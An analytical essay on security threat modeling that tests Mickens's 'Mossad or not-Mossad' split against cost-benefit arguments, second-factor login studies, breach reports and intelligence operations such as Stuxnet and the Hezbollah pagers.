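# Ordinary attackers and intelligence agencies: the two-tier split in security threat modeling

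## Where the two-tier split comes from and what it claims

Security practitioners often sort attackers into two kinds. The first is everyday attackers, such as thieves after card numbers, spammers and nosy acquaintances, who can be stopped with a good password and some care. The second is intelligence agencies, such as Israel's Mossad or the United States' National Security Agency (NSA), and nothing an ordinary person does will stop them. *This World of Ours* (2014), a comic essay by the computer scientist James Mickens for a computing magazine, is the best-known statement of this two-tier split. People often take the split as advice to do the basics and stop worrying.

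### Threat models

A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do, and which defenses are worth having against them. In *Don't Get Hacked!*, a handbook for home users, Steven Bellovin (2026) gives the version he teaches to graduate students: what are you trying to protect, and against whom? He illustrates it with two bicycle thefts. One owner ran a strong lock through only the front wheel, so a thief without tools opened the quick-release lever and took the rest of the bike. Another owner used a weak cable, and a thief with a bolt cutter or a lot of time took the whole bike. The thieves differed in what they could do and how much of the bike they wanted, and neither owner had prepared for the kind of thief who came.

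Defenders call the attacker the adversary and describe adversaries by capability and motive. Capability includes skill, money, staff, physical access and tools. One prized tool is the zero-day, a software flaw that attackers can use before its maker knows of it or has fixed it, so even a user who installs every update on the day it appears is vulnerable. Bellovin recalls that Bob Morris, one of his mentors, said spies also use burglary, bribery and blackmail. Motive determines whom adversaries target and how long they keep trying. The ordinary criminals Bellovin describes want money or the use of a computer, for instance to send spam, and hardly care whose computer it is, while a laid-off employee with good computer skills and a grudge cares very much about whose it is.

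Ross Anderson writes in *Who is the Opponent?*, a chapter of the third edition of his textbook *Security Engineering*, that nobody can protect a complex system against all possible threats and still get useful work out of it at a reasonable cost. Defenders therefore have to choose which threats to protect against, and the choice depends on their likely opponents. He also wants defenders to ask how certain their assessment is and how it might change over the system's lifetime. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism*, similarly describes threat modeling as working out which measures make sense in a particular situation. He writes that experts do it to avoid being distracted by irrelevant risks.

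Lists of opponents can get long, which makes a list with only two entries appealing. Packt's *Common Answers to "What's Your Threat Model?"* lists people with a user account on the machine, people with an administrator's account, the internet provider, the cloud provider, the coffee shop's network and the NSA, among others. Anderson sorts opponents by motive into just four classes: governments acting for reasons of state, criminals after money, researchers who hunt for flaws, and people with personal reasons, from bullies to stalkers.

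### Mickens's essay

Mickens wrote the essay while he was a researcher in the distributed systems group at Microsoft's lab in Redmond, and it appeared in *;login:*, the magazine of the computing association USENIX. He complains that security researchers have the wrong priorities and spend their effort on exotic attacks, such as taking over a pacemaker with a garage door opener and a Pringles can. He says 0.002 percent of the population has both a pacemaker and bitter enemies among electronics hobbyists, a figure he plainly made up. Meanwhile, he says, nobody has given him the one thing he wants, an automatic way to make strong, memorable passwords, with a different one for each website. He compares researchers who decline to work on passwords to wartime physicists who skip radar and the atomic bomb to study how bumblebees fly.

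Mickens is just as rude about the way researchers write. He compares the threat-model section of a security paper to the script of a soap opera, full of villains whose powers are fantastic yet oddly limited. Researchers also like to begin by assuming that a public key cryptosystem exists, which in practice means that strangers already have a way to find and trust one another's encryption keys. Mickens says that setting this up and running it is the hard part. He later criticizes schemes that require programmers to label every variable in a program with security information, which he thinks about six people alive can do correctly. Throughout the jokes, he is criticizing researchers for designing for imaginary villains and users.

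Real threat models, he writes, are much simpler: "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad." Against not-Mossad, a reader who picks a good password and ignores emails from pill sellers will probably be fine. Against the Mossad, he says, the reader will die, and encrypting web traffic won't help. He jokes that the agency will use a drone to replace the victim's phone with a piece of uranium shaped like a phone. Hardware tampering does happen, though, and Anderson describes American agencies intercepting exported routers to install surveillance implants.

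The small figure accompanying this passage has three columns rather than two. In the first, a former partner breaks into the reader's email and publishes their correspondence with a My Little Pony fan club. The solution is strong passwords. In the second, organized criminals break in and send spam under the reader's name. The solution is strong passwords plus common sense, meaning not clicking on adverts for herbal Viagra. In the third, the attacker is the Mossad, and the solutions are magical amulets, or faking one's death and moving into a submarine. Mickens notes underneath that the Mossad will succeed anyway.

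The two tiers in the prose are the figure's three columns with two of them merged. The former partner and the criminals share a remedy, the strong password, but not much else. The criminals target victims in bulk, while the former partner has chosen one person, probably knows the name of that person's first pet, and may have handled their phone many times. Mickens can merge the two because he sorts attackers by what stops them. If a strong password doesn't stop the former partner, the first column doesn't belong in the same tier as the second.

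### Kid sisters and governments

The idea of two levels is older than the essay. Schneier (1996) opened the preface to the second edition of *Applied Cryptography*, his handbook on codes and ciphers, by dividing cryptography into the kind that stops your kid sister from reading your files and the kind that stops major governments. He said the book was about the second kind.

Schneier explains his test for security with a letter locked in a safe. If the safe is hidden somewhere in New York, the letter is protected only by obscurity. The letter is secure if the world's best safecrackers still cannot read it after being given the safe, its design and a hundred identical safes with their combinations to study. For a long time, Schneier wrote, only militaries had cryptography that good, and private people were powerless against agencies that spent billions on breaking codes. Two decades of public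 research had changed this, and laypeople could now protect themselves against the most powerful adversaries, perhaps for years to come.

He also thought that average people needed it. They might be planning a political campaign, designing a product, having an affair or living in a country that does not respect privacy. The preface was also prompted by politics. Two years earlier, the Clinton administration had approved the Clipper chip, part of an encryption standard meant to preserve the government's ability to listen in. He thought laws did not protect people enough and that they needed mathematics too.

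Schneier sorts defenses into two groups and aims for the stronger one, while Mickens sorts attackers and gives up on stopping the stronger group. The two positions concern different things, although they look like opposites. Anderson points out that engineers can design some components, such as cryptography, to resist all reasonable adversaries, but that this is much less true of complex real-world systems. The government in Schneier's 1996 preface tries to read an encrypted file, whereas the Mossad in Mickens's 2014 essay ignores the encryption and replaces the phone, which can harm the owner even if the cipher is never broken.

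Schneier has since moved some way toward the later view. In 2025 he wrote that if the NSA wants access to someone's phone, it can get it, and that encryption does not help against such a sophisticated, targeted attack. He still recommends encryption because even the NSA can target only so many people, and encryption protects everyone else from mass surveillance, the collection of data on whole populations. Mickens's two-tier split leaves out this benefit, because in his version an agency matters only if it is targeting you.

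### Three claims

Every attacker either is or is not the Mossad, so "Mossad or not-Mossad" is true by definition. The saying has content only because it attaches a prediction to each category and allows no third prediction. It amounts to three claims.

1. The sufficiency claim: ordinary diligence stops ordinary attackers. Ordinary diligence means defenses within anyone's reach, namely unique passwords, a second login factor (a code or device on top of the password), prompt updates, and caution with unexpected messages. Mickens asks for even less, just the password and the caution, and he does say "probably".
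2. The futility claim: no defense helps against an intelligence agency that wants your data. The last four words matter, because an agency that collects everyone's traffic in passing is a different problem from one that has picked you out.
3. The exhaustiveness claim: no important attackers lie between the two groups. Mickens never argues for this one. It comes in with the words "either" and "or".

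The claim that the two tiers cover all attackers would fail if there were intermediate adversaries, whom ordinary diligence does not reliably stop but who lack the reach of a leading intelligence agency. One such attacker would be a minor exception, but many of them, or a few with a lot of victims, would leave a real gap in the rule.

The two parts of the advice depend on these claims to different degrees. "Do the basics" needs only part of the sufficiency claim, since the basics could be worth doing even if they stopped only half of all ordinary attackers. "Stop worrying" needs much more, and which claim matters depends on the person. If no agency has any reason to pursue someone, the futility claim makes no difference to them. They do depend on exhaustiveness, because an intermediate adversary with an interest in them would be a reason to add defenses, and those defenses might well work.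 For a dissident whom an agency does want, the advice depends entirely on the futility claim, and if that claim is wrong, giving up could do them serious harm.

Some people who train the public in security saw that danger at the time. *Threat Modeling* (2015), a handout from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, is subtitled "Because resistance actually isn't futile" and warns readers against "privacy nihilism", the belief that digital security is impossible. It grants that trying to block every threat all the time is a recipe for failure, but says readers can still protect themselves by working out what they need to protect and from whom, and then countering those threats.

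### A joke that people use

*Mickens on Security* (Schneier, 2015) reposted the Mossad passage in August 2015 for the amusement of the blog's readers and drew 55 comments. The thread is not a survey of the profession, but its objections are good. Evan predicted that the line between the two groups would blur as cybercrime grew more profitable, because current and former intelligence staff could make a lot of money selling their techniques to criminals and private companies. Daniel asked which group included the Impact Team, the hackers who had just broken into the adultery website Ashley Madison. WDS mentioned the breaches at Sony and Target and the many people "in the middle" who had been harmed by someone else's poor security. GNUtoo proposed more categories, including "Half-Mossad" for agencies that spy on everyone without picking targets. All four disputed the claim that the two categories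 are exhaustive, whatever they thought of the other two claims.

Other readers found this faintly absurd. Agate called the piece a frustrated comic rant and told everyone to find a sense of humor. Noah pointed out that the same essay claims the Girl Scouts are a front for the Yakuza. Nix compared the critics to someone who faults the economics of Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, a satire that recommends the Irish poor sell their children as food. Daniel replied in the same thread that Swift's mockery works because his underlying point about how Ireland treated its poor was right, while he thought Mickens's underlying point was wrong.

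Daniel is too hard on the essay but right about the method. Testing the uranium phone would be silly, and even holding Mickens to the exact wording of the futility claim would be a little unfair, because he exaggerates as a joke and his stated point is that security people should get their priorities straight. That point could hold even if all three claims were false. For example, passwords might deserve more research than pacemakers even if there were many intermediate adversaries. It is fair to test the rule that readers take from the essay, provided that people do act on it.

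In December 2016, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda explained in *I'm giving up on PGP* why he would no longer keep a long-term key for PGP, a long-established system for encrypting email. He had been a committed user, and once took a two-hour train ride to have a stranger vouch for his key. His reasons for giving it up were mostly practical. He got at most two encrypted emails a year, and a long-term key is only as safe as its owner's worst habits during the years it is in use. But one of his arguments relied on the two-tier split. He doubted that there was any attacker against whom long-term keys made sense. The average adversary probably could not tamper with private messages on Twitter, so people could use those to check each other's keys. Against an intelligence agency, no choice of key would help, because "the Mossad will do Mossad things to your machine".

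A long-term key would help only against someone strong enough to interfere with Twitter messages but too weak to break into the computer itself. Valsorda drops the defense because he cannot think of anyone who fits that description, so his decision depends on the claim that the two tiers cover every attacker. But he does not follow the split completely. He also wants systems in which an attacker who succeeds today cannot read yesterday's messages, and someone who believed that nothing helps against a strong attacker would have less reason to care about that. Schneier (2016), in *Giving Up on PGP*, called the essay excellent, though his complaint about PGP was mainly that it is hard to use correctly.

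In August 2025 the software developer Jacob Kaplan-Moss linked to Mickens's essay as a "classic paper in the threat modeling literature canon" and called it both hilarious and insightful. Bellovin's handbook, written a year later and mostly serious, uses a similar division. It is for people who face generic criminals. It excludes spies, but also disgruntled former employees, who don't fit Mickens's category of intelligence agencies.

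But Bellovin's version is more careful than the saying. He writes that a reader targeted by a major intelligence agency needs "far different advice", which implies that there is advice to give, and he insists that no government has unlimited resources for surveillance and hacking. He also recognizes people in between, such as the targets of stalkers and abusive partners, and several chapters have an extra section for readers at greater risk. He even hedges the claim that basic precautions are enough against ordinary attackers, since hackers are sometimes better than the defenders for a while. His four most important pieces of advice fit on an index card: keeping software up to date, using a second login factor, believing nothing you receive, and taking extra precautions if you are at enhanced risk.

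## Why ordinary diligence is often enough

The serious case for the two-tier split is economic. People have limited time, money and patience for security, so they should spend them where they make a difference. A good password helps a lot against criminals who guess passwords in bulk, but time spent preparing for the Mossad is wasted if no defense works against it.

### What advice costs

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research had worked out much of this argument five years before Mickens's essay. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) thought people were being rational when they ignored security advice, because following it would burden them more than the attacks did. The usual explanations were that they were lazy or didn't understand the danger.

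Everyone who follows a piece of security advice spends effort on it, often daily, but only the people who would otherwise have become victims benefit. Suppose that a fraction p of users suffer an attack each year, that each victim loses H, and that the advice lowers p by Δp. On average, the advice is worth following only if the effort it takes each user per year is worth less than Δp × H. Herley complained that security experts usually check only whether advice reduces risk at all, which in effect treats users' time as having no value. In one of his examples, an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. That averages six minutes per user per year, so even advice that stopped the attack completely would be worth following only if it took less than a second a day.

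Herley did a similar calculation for phishing, in which criminals pose as a bank or another trusted organization to collect passwords. He put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. Experts told users to inspect web addresses, and the instructions grew longer as phishers moved from misspelled company names to correct names in the wrong part of the address. If each user spent a minute a day on this, they would spend 365 minutes a year to prevent an average of 2.2 minutes of cleanup, and the advice would do 164 times as much harm as phishing itself.

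Herley wrote that most security advice probably does some good, and he did not conclude that people should stop choosing good passwords. He wanted experts to rank the advice, drop what no longer helps and find out how often each attack really happens. His calculations also depend on American banks having refunded almost all stolen money. A bank can't refund the victim in Mickens's figure whose former partner has published their email, so H can be much larger for that victim than for someone who spends an afternoon on the phone with the bank.

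Herley's judgment about password reuse is now outdated. Users at the time had about 25 accounts and six or seven passwords, so each password served about four sites. Herley thought that using a different password for every site would roughly quadruple the work for little gain, since reuse seemed to matter only if a phisher or a dishonest employee stole one of the passwords. He left out criminals who steal a website's whole password database and try the passwords on other sites. A decade later, Google (2019) traced most attempts to hijack its users' accounts to bots using passwords from other companies' breaches. Password managers, which generate and store passwords, have also removed much of the work. Herley's method can account for these changes, but someone has to redo the calculation whenever the attackers or the tools change.

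### Adding up the attackers

Herley's test looks at one kind of attack at a time. The two-tier split is about several kinds of attacker at once, so the sum needs a term for each group:

yearly cost = cost of the defense + the sum over attacker groups of (chance of attack × chance of success × loss)

The best defense is the one with the lowest total of security spending and expected losses. A hypothetical small business could spend nothing on security, $1,000 a year on basic precautions, or $20,000 a year on a heavy defense. Each year there is a 50 percent chance that ordinary attackers try to break in, and each successful attack costs the business $50,000. They succeed 60 percent of the time against no defense, 3 percent against the basic one, and 1 percent against the heavy one. There is also a 0.1 percent chance each year that an intelligence agency tries to break in. It would succeed 99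 percent of the time against no defense, 95 percent against the basic one, and 80 percent against the heavy one, and a success would cost the business $500,000.

The expected cost of the basic defense, in thousands of dollars, is 1 + (0.5 × 0.03 × 50) + (0.001 × 0.95 × 500), or about 2.2. The expected cost is 15.5 with no defense and 20.7 with the heavy defense, so the basic defense is by far the cheapest option and the two-tier split leads to the right choice.

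The agency hardly affects this result because it so rarely attacks. Even a heavy defense that stopped it every time would save the business only $475 a year compared with the basic one. But if the agency's yearly chance of attacking rises above about 25 percent, the heavy defense has the lowest total cost, even though it still fails against the agency four times out of five. A dissident might well face odds like that. The economic argument therefore doesn't depend on the claim that defending against an agency is futile, and it can justify a heavy defense for the few people an agency probably will pursue.

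We can now add a middle group that is more capable than ordinary criminals and interested in this business in particular. It has a 5 percent chance of attacking each year, and a successful attack costs the business $1 million. Its attacks succeed 90 percent of the time against no defense, 70 percent against the basic defense and 10 percent against the heavy one.

| Yearly cost in thousands of dollars | No defense | Basic | Heavy |
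|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the defense | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Average loss to ordinary attackers | 15 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Average loss to the agency | 0.495 | 0.475 | 0.4 |
| Total with two groups | 15.5 | 2.2 | 20.7 |
| Average loss to the middle group | 45 | 35 | 5 |
| Total with three groups | 60.5 | 37.2 | 25.7 |

The heavy defense now has the lower total cost. Each percentage point added to the yearly chance of an attack by the middle group adds 7 to the total cost of the basic defense but only 1 to that of the heavy one, and the totals are equal at a chance of about 3 percent. Above that, the two-tier split gives the owner the wrong answer, so it is good advice only where the middle group is nearly empty.

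The exact crossing point applies only to this example, and it depends on how well the heavy defense works. If the heavy defense failed against the middle group half the time instead of one time in ten, the basic defense would still be the better buy at a 5 percent chance of attack. The calculation also uses averages, so an owner whom a million-dollar loss would bankrupt might sensibly pay for the heavy defense even when the chance of attack is below 3 percent, for the same reason that people buy fire insurance. In all these cases the basic defense is still worth its price, because it cuts the three-group total from 60.5 to 37.2.

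### Claims that nobody can refute

These sums need real data, and Herley had little of it in 2009. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) argued that the problem went deeper than missing data. He started from the fact that people can observe that a computer is insecure when someone breaks in, but can never observe that it is secure, because an attack may still come tomorrow.

One successful attack can disprove the claim that a precaution is enough, but no observation can disprove the claim that a precaution is necessary, because that would require finding someone who skips it and is certain never to suffer for it. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but this doesn't prove the password was safe, because the account could still be broken into. People therefore keep adding precautions in response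 to new attacks, including imaginary ones, and never have evidence that would justify removing any. Following the advice to memorize a different random password for each of 100 accounts would be equivalent to memorizing the first 1,362 digits of pi.

Herley argues that the phrase "a sufficiently motivated attacker" is too vague to test, because nobody can convincingly show that a real attacker has met the condition. Mickens's Mossad is a named version of much the same attacker. Almost any precaution looks necessary when the threat model includes the Mossad. The best thing about the two-tier split is probably that it leaves the Mossad out, which gives defenders a reason to stop adding precautions.

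But the futility claim has the defect that Herley describes. If someone the Mossad is after stays unharmed, a believer can always say that the agency hasn't got to them yet or didn't want them enough. The sufficiency claim can be tested, because it is weakened whenever an ordinary criminal breaks into the account of someone who took ordinary precautions.

JimFIve, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), objected to Herley's framing on the grounds that security is a spectrum, with a gray area between the plainly broken and the safe where one has to ask "insecure to whom, your neighbor or the NSA?" That is a fair point about how practitioners talk, and naming the attacker does make a claim more precise, but Herley had anticipated the objection. Suppose someone claims only that a precaution makes people safer, and a study then finds no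 difference between those who take it and those who don't. Its defenders can still reply that it is a backup, like lifeboats on a ship that has not sunk, that attackers have not yet discovered the gap, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the sample.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024), a paper on the philosophy of security, proposes that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as Karl Popper thought scientific theories do and Imre Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. This works well for claims that a defense is enough, since each break-in is a counterexample. It doesn't help anyone get rid of a useless defense, because such a defense never produces a counterexample.

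Herley also suggested a more practical approach, which is to state the conditions under which a precaution should help and then compare people who use it with people who don't. In 2016 he thought experts could only guess whether checking emails for suspicious links was a better use of effort than turning on a second login factor. Google and Microsoft have since published figures for the second factor.

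### What a second login factor stops

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) studied the extra checks that Google shows when a sign-in looks suspicious, for instance because it comes from a new country. It matched records of known attacks against Google's logs for February to May 2018 to see whether each attacker got past the check. The data covered 300,000 checks shown to bots, about 51,000 shown to phishers and 453 shown to attackers targeting a particular person.

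A code sent by text message stopped every bot, 96 percent of the phishing attempts and 76 percent of the targeted ones. A prompt on the owner's phone asking them to confirm the sign-in stopped every bot, 99 percent of the phishing attempts and 90 percent of the targeted ones. Questions were much weaker. When Google asked where the owner usually signed in, phishers got through 90 percent of the time, probably because their fake pages had already asked the victim the same thing. In its public announcement, Google gave slightly different figures for adding a recovery phone number, which it said blocked up to 99 percent of bulk phishing and 66 percent of targeted attacks.

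These results fit well with the claim that ordinary diligence is enough against attackers who work in bulk. The 100 percent figure for bots overstates the check's effectiveness a little, since some bots only test whether a password works and may never try to answer the check. The phishing figures are more impressive because the people in that sample had already handed over their passwords, through carelessness or bad luck.

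The block rates for targeted attacks probably overstate how well victims are protected. They come from only 214 accounts, and Doerfler and colleagues did not always know how the attackers worked, though many used phishing messages written for one victim. The rates are also measured per check, while a victim cares whether anyone ever gets in. An attacker who wants one particular person can try again, and the successful attacks in the sample took between one and nine checks. If an attacker had three independent tries at a text-message code, a 76 percent block rate would leave only 44 percent of victims safe. Real tries are not independent, so the true figure could be much better, but the gap between bulk and targeted attackers is probably wider than the block rates of 96 and 76 percent suggest. This is a problem for Mickens's decision to group the former partner with the spammers.

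The checks also inconvenience users. About half of legitimate users failed to sign in when shown one, although 97 percent got into their accounts within a short time. Google limits this inconvenience by showing the checks mainly when a sign-in looks suspicious. This is close to Herley's 2009 recommendation that the burden of a precaution be proportional to the number of people the attack hurts.

Microsoft's study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), examined workplace accounts that showed suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample by hand and confirmed 1,525 break-ins at accounts with a second factor and 15,195 at accounts without one. To estimate the total, the researchers used a method from epidemiology for counting drug users, who tend not to report themselves. They estimated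 what share of all break-ins the specialists had caught, then divided the confirmed number by that share. For accounts with a second factor, they put the share between 2.2 and 3.0 percent, which gives a total of about 59,000 break-ins.

By this estimate, attackers got into 1.0071 percent of the accounts without a second factor and 0.0079 percent of the accounts with one, a reduction of 99.2 percent. Meyer and colleagues also examined 7,861 accounts where the attacker had the right password and tried to use it. The second factor stopped 98.6 percent of these attacks. Text-message codes failed 1.66 percent of the time and codes from an authenticator app 0.99 percent.

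All six researchers worked on identity or security at Microsoft or in its AI for Good lab, so the company was measuring the safety of its own product. They also didn't assign the second factor at random. Organizations that turn it on probably take other sensible precautions too, which may account for some of the 99.2 percent. The result for leaked passwords is harder to explain away, because in those cases the attacker already had everything except the second factor.

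The same figures also partly support Herley. Attackers got into about 1 percent of the unprotected accounts in five months, or roughly 2.4 percent a year at that rate, while the invented business with no defense had a 30 percent chance of losing to ordinary attackers. With 2.4 percent in place of 30, the basic defense would come out only about $160 a year ahead of no defense. People have many accounts, and criminals have other ways to hurt them, so the true chance of some loss is higher. Still, a precaution against something this rare is worthwhile only if it takes little time and money. A second factor meets that standard, but reading web addresses for a minute every day takes too much time.

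### How attackers get into organizations

The account studies do not cover prompt updates, the third item in ordinary diligence. The best-known source on updates is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which counts how often attackers used each route into organizations. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Abuse of stolen login details fell to 13 percent and, for the first time in the report's 19 years, was not the most common route.

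Attackers who exploit software flaws don't need anyone's password, which seems to be a problem for Mickens's advice, since it covers only passwords and suspicious emails. It is less clearly a problem for ordinary diligence as a whole, since many victims had not installed the fixes. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of critical flaws in 2025, 12 percentage points fewer than the year before. Verizon explains that organizations often have too many flaws to fix and too little time. A home user can let a phone update itself overnight, but a company has to find every affected machine and check that the fix doesn't break anything, so Herley's point about limited effort applies to companies too.

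Verizon's percentages are shares of successful breaches, so they don't measure how many organizations kept attackers out. If more companies turned on a second factor and stolen passwords stopped working, the share for software flaws would rise even if attackers exploited no more flaws than before. The 31 percent also doesn't show how many victims could have installed a fix in time. A break-in would count against the sufficiency claim only if the victim had installed the fix in time or the attacker used a flaw that had no fix yet. Always assuming that victims were careless would make the sufficiency claim as impossible to refute as the futility claim.

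Other counts rank the routes differently. Palmer (2026) reported in *Compromised Logins Surge as the Most Common Entry Point for Ransomware* that the security company Sophos found phishing, password guessing and other attacks on logins had overtaken software flaws as the most common way in for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), from the security arm of an insurer, shows software flaws catching up. Among ransomware cases with a known entry point, 28 percent began with an exploited internet-facing service in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14 percent the quarter before. Each company sees mostly its own customers, so the ranking is unsettled, but updates and second factors both matter in either case.

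### Getting past a careful person

Criminals can get past a second factor by tricking its owner. In the most common trick, the victim types a password into a fake login page, which immediately passes it to the real site. The real site sends the victim a code, the victim types that into the fake page too, and the criminal uses it before it expires. Doerfler and colleagues thought this was probably why phishers passed 4 percent of the text-message checks. Phishers passed only 1 percent of the phone prompts, perhaps because a prompt shows the device and location behind the sign-in, and an alert owner may notice that both are wrong.

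A security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or connects to a phone, blocks this attack by checking the site's address before it responds. A fake page has the wrong address, so the criminal gets nothing to pass on. Security keys stopped every attack in Google's data, including two targeted ones, although the sample was tiny. Passkeys, which many phones and browsers now offer in place of passwords, also tie the login to the real site's address. A stronger defense against this particular attack is therefore already available to anyone, and it takes no skill at spotting fakes.

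A second factor doesn't help if the site lets people bypass it. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) tested 71 websites by opening accounts, setting up a second factor and then pretending to have lost it. Many of the sites let the user switch it off with only access to the account's email address. At those sites, the second factor protects the account only if the owner's email is secure.

Other criminals wait until someone has signed in. The site then gives that person's browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps them signed in from page to page. Malware on the computer can copy the token, and a criminal who presents it to the site may not be asked for a password or a code. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* stresses this weakness, though SpyCloud has a reason to, since it sells protection against stolen logins. It also cites Verizon's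 finding that 73 percent of ransomware victims had login details leaked or were infected with data-stealing malware in the year before the attack. That doesn't prove the leaks caused the attacks, since organizations that escaped ransomware may have leaked login details nearly as often.

Caution still helps, because such malware often needs the user's cooperation. Beazley Security traced 19 percent of its ransomware cases to malware, mostly through ClickFix, a trick in which a web page shows a fake error or test with instructions to paste a command into the visitor's computer. Someone who never pastes commands from strange web pages is safe from this trick. It is unclear how long such rules will work against AI-written deception.

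A careful person can do much less to protect data that a company holds. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of the American health system, and locked its computers with ransomware. For weeks, hospitals and pharmacies had trouble getting paid. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of the parent company UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that the intruders had used stolen login details on a remote-access portal that didn't require a second factor to log in. The company paid a $22 million ransom and later estimated that the breach had affected about 190 million people.

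Many of those people had probably never heard of Change Healthcare, and their own passwords made no difference. But the missing defense was an ordinary one that, by Microsoft's figures, stops nearly all attackers who have only a stolen password. Such cases are common. Outside companies were involved in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data, and SpyCloud attributes most of those to login failures such as a missing second factor.

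The cost formula shows why a company might leave such a gap even if it calculates correctly. The company weighs the price of the defense against its own losses, but much of the harm falls on patients, who have no say in the decision. Herley used the economists' word "externality" for the effort that security experts impose on users, and it also fits the harm that careless companies impose on patients. Afterwards, patients can freeze their credit files to make it harder for a thief to borrow in their names, but they cannot change their medical histories as they would a password.

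## Whether an intelligence agency can be stopped

The claim that defending against an intelligence agency is futile depends on an argument that people rarely write out: a determined agency gets in eventually, so defense doesn't change the outcome, so effort spent on defense is wasted. The first premise has good evidence behind it, but the second doesn't follow from it, because targets also care how long the break-in takes, what the agency finds, whether anyone notices, and whether the agency tries at all.

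### Break-ins that careful targets did not prevent

Iran kept the control computers at its uranium enrichment plant in Natanz off the internet, but the Stuxnet worm reached them anyway. Investigators widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted to it. The worm spread through USB sticks and local networks using four zero-days in Windows, and it probably entered the plant with outside contractors' equipment. There it changed the speed of the centrifuges that enrich uranium until some of them broke, while the operators' screens showed recordings of normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges.

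Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, was also careful. Because phones can reveal their owners' locations, the group moved to simpler devices such as pagers, which receive messages without sending any (Stanford CIS, 2024). The Mossad then sold it the pagers. Former agents said on American television that they had used shell companies, including one in Hungary, to trick the Taiwanese pager company Gold Apollo into a partnership (Fortune, 2024). One of them said Hezbollah's buyers had "zero clue that they are buying from the Mossad." The Mossad had begun a similar operation with walkie-talkies ten years earlier. The pagers were assembled in Israel under the agency's supervision, according to a Washington Post account discussed in *More Details on Israel Sabotaging Hezbollah Pagers and Walkie-Talkies* (Schneier, 2024).

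By September 2024 Hezbollah's members were carrying 5,000 of these pagers, each with explosives inside. Israel set them off on September 17, and the walkie-talkies exploded the next day. A better password would not have protected any of the victims. *Kill Lists* (Goodfriend, 2024) reports 12 deaths and more than 2,000 injuries across Lebanon and Syria from the pagers, and at least 25 more deaths and 750 injuries from the walkie-talkies.

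The pagers are uncomfortably close to Mickens's joke about the uranium phone, and readers of his essay have since joked that somebody at the Mossad must have read it. Schneier had reposted the joke in 2015, but his post on the day of the explosions, *Remotely Exploding Pagers* (Schneier, 2024), doesn't mention Mickens. The attack reminded him of a real case from 1996, 18 years before Mickens's essay, when Israel killed Yahya Ayyash, a Hamas bombmaker, with explosives hidden in his cellphone.

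In Operation Triangulation, which the Russian security company Kaspersky disclosed in June 2023, attackers took over iPhones without their owners tapping anything. They sent an invisible iMessage with a malicious attachment, which the phone processed automatically. The attack combined four zero-days, one of which relied on an undocumented feature of Apple's chips. Many of the victims worked at Kaspersky, and the earliest traces dated from 2019. Russia's security service blamed the NSA and accused Apple of helping, which Apple denied. Kaspersky did not name a culprit, but it is reasonable to infer from the skill and expense involved that an intelligence agency was responsible.

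All three cases support the first premise, but the words "determined" and "eventually" make it hard to test, much like the "sufficiently motivated attacker" that Herley complained about. Commenting on Schneier's 2015 post, a reader called Road Runner pointed out that Osama bin Laden survived for about ten years as the top target of the world's most advanced attacker. He lived without a phone or an internet connection, which few people would accept as a security measure. The United States eventually found him, which is consistent with the first premise, but hiding still seems to have made a difference to him.

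### What defense costs the attacker

Suppose an agency has $1,000,000 a year for breaking into phones. If each break-in costs $100, it can afford 10,000 targets. If better defenses raise the cost to $10,000, it can afford only 100. The defenses still fail for those 100 people. The other 9,900 are safe from this agency for the year, even though it could have broken into any one of their phones.

So the second premise rests on confusing what an agency can do to any one person with what it can do to everyone. The futility claim is reasonable for someone who is certain to be among the 100. But most people who worry about an agency don't know where they are on its list, and making a break-in more expensive can put them among the targets the agency can't afford.

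A real agency's cost per target isn't fixed, because the agency may spend heavily to develop an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and then reuse it for almost nothing. If the exploit costs $900,000 to develop and $10 per target to use, a $1,000,000 budget again covers 10,000 targets, and the defenses seem to have made no difference.

But each use also risks discovery. Suppose each use carries a 1 percent chance that someone notices the attack and gets the flaw fixed. The agency then has a 37 percent chance of still having a secret exploit after 100 uses, and less than a 1 percent chance after 500. It therefore has a reason to save the exploit for people it especially wants to target, even though using it on one more person costs only $10.

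The Triangulation attackers seem to have worried about this. Before installing their full spying program, they ran smaller programs that inspected the phone, apparently to check that it belonged to a real target and not a researcher. Their program also disappeared when the owner restarted the phone, so they had to break in again and risk discovery again. Kaspersky eventually caught them by monitoring traffic on its own office Wi-Fi. Apple then fixed the flaws for every iPhone owner who installed the updates. Kaspersky had failed to keep the attackers out, but by detecting them it deprived them of a set of zero-days that had probably been very expensive.

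The isolation of the plant in Natanz didn't keep Stuxnet out, but it made the attack harder and probably helped to expose it. The attackers couldn't steer the worm over the internet once it was inside, so they had to build their instructions into it in advance and let it spread by itself. It spread to roughly 100,000 computers, mostly in Iran, and a small Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010. Even Mickens's imaginary attack might be detected. Karl Lembke, another reader in the 2015 thread, objected that uranium is heavy and he would notice the difference.

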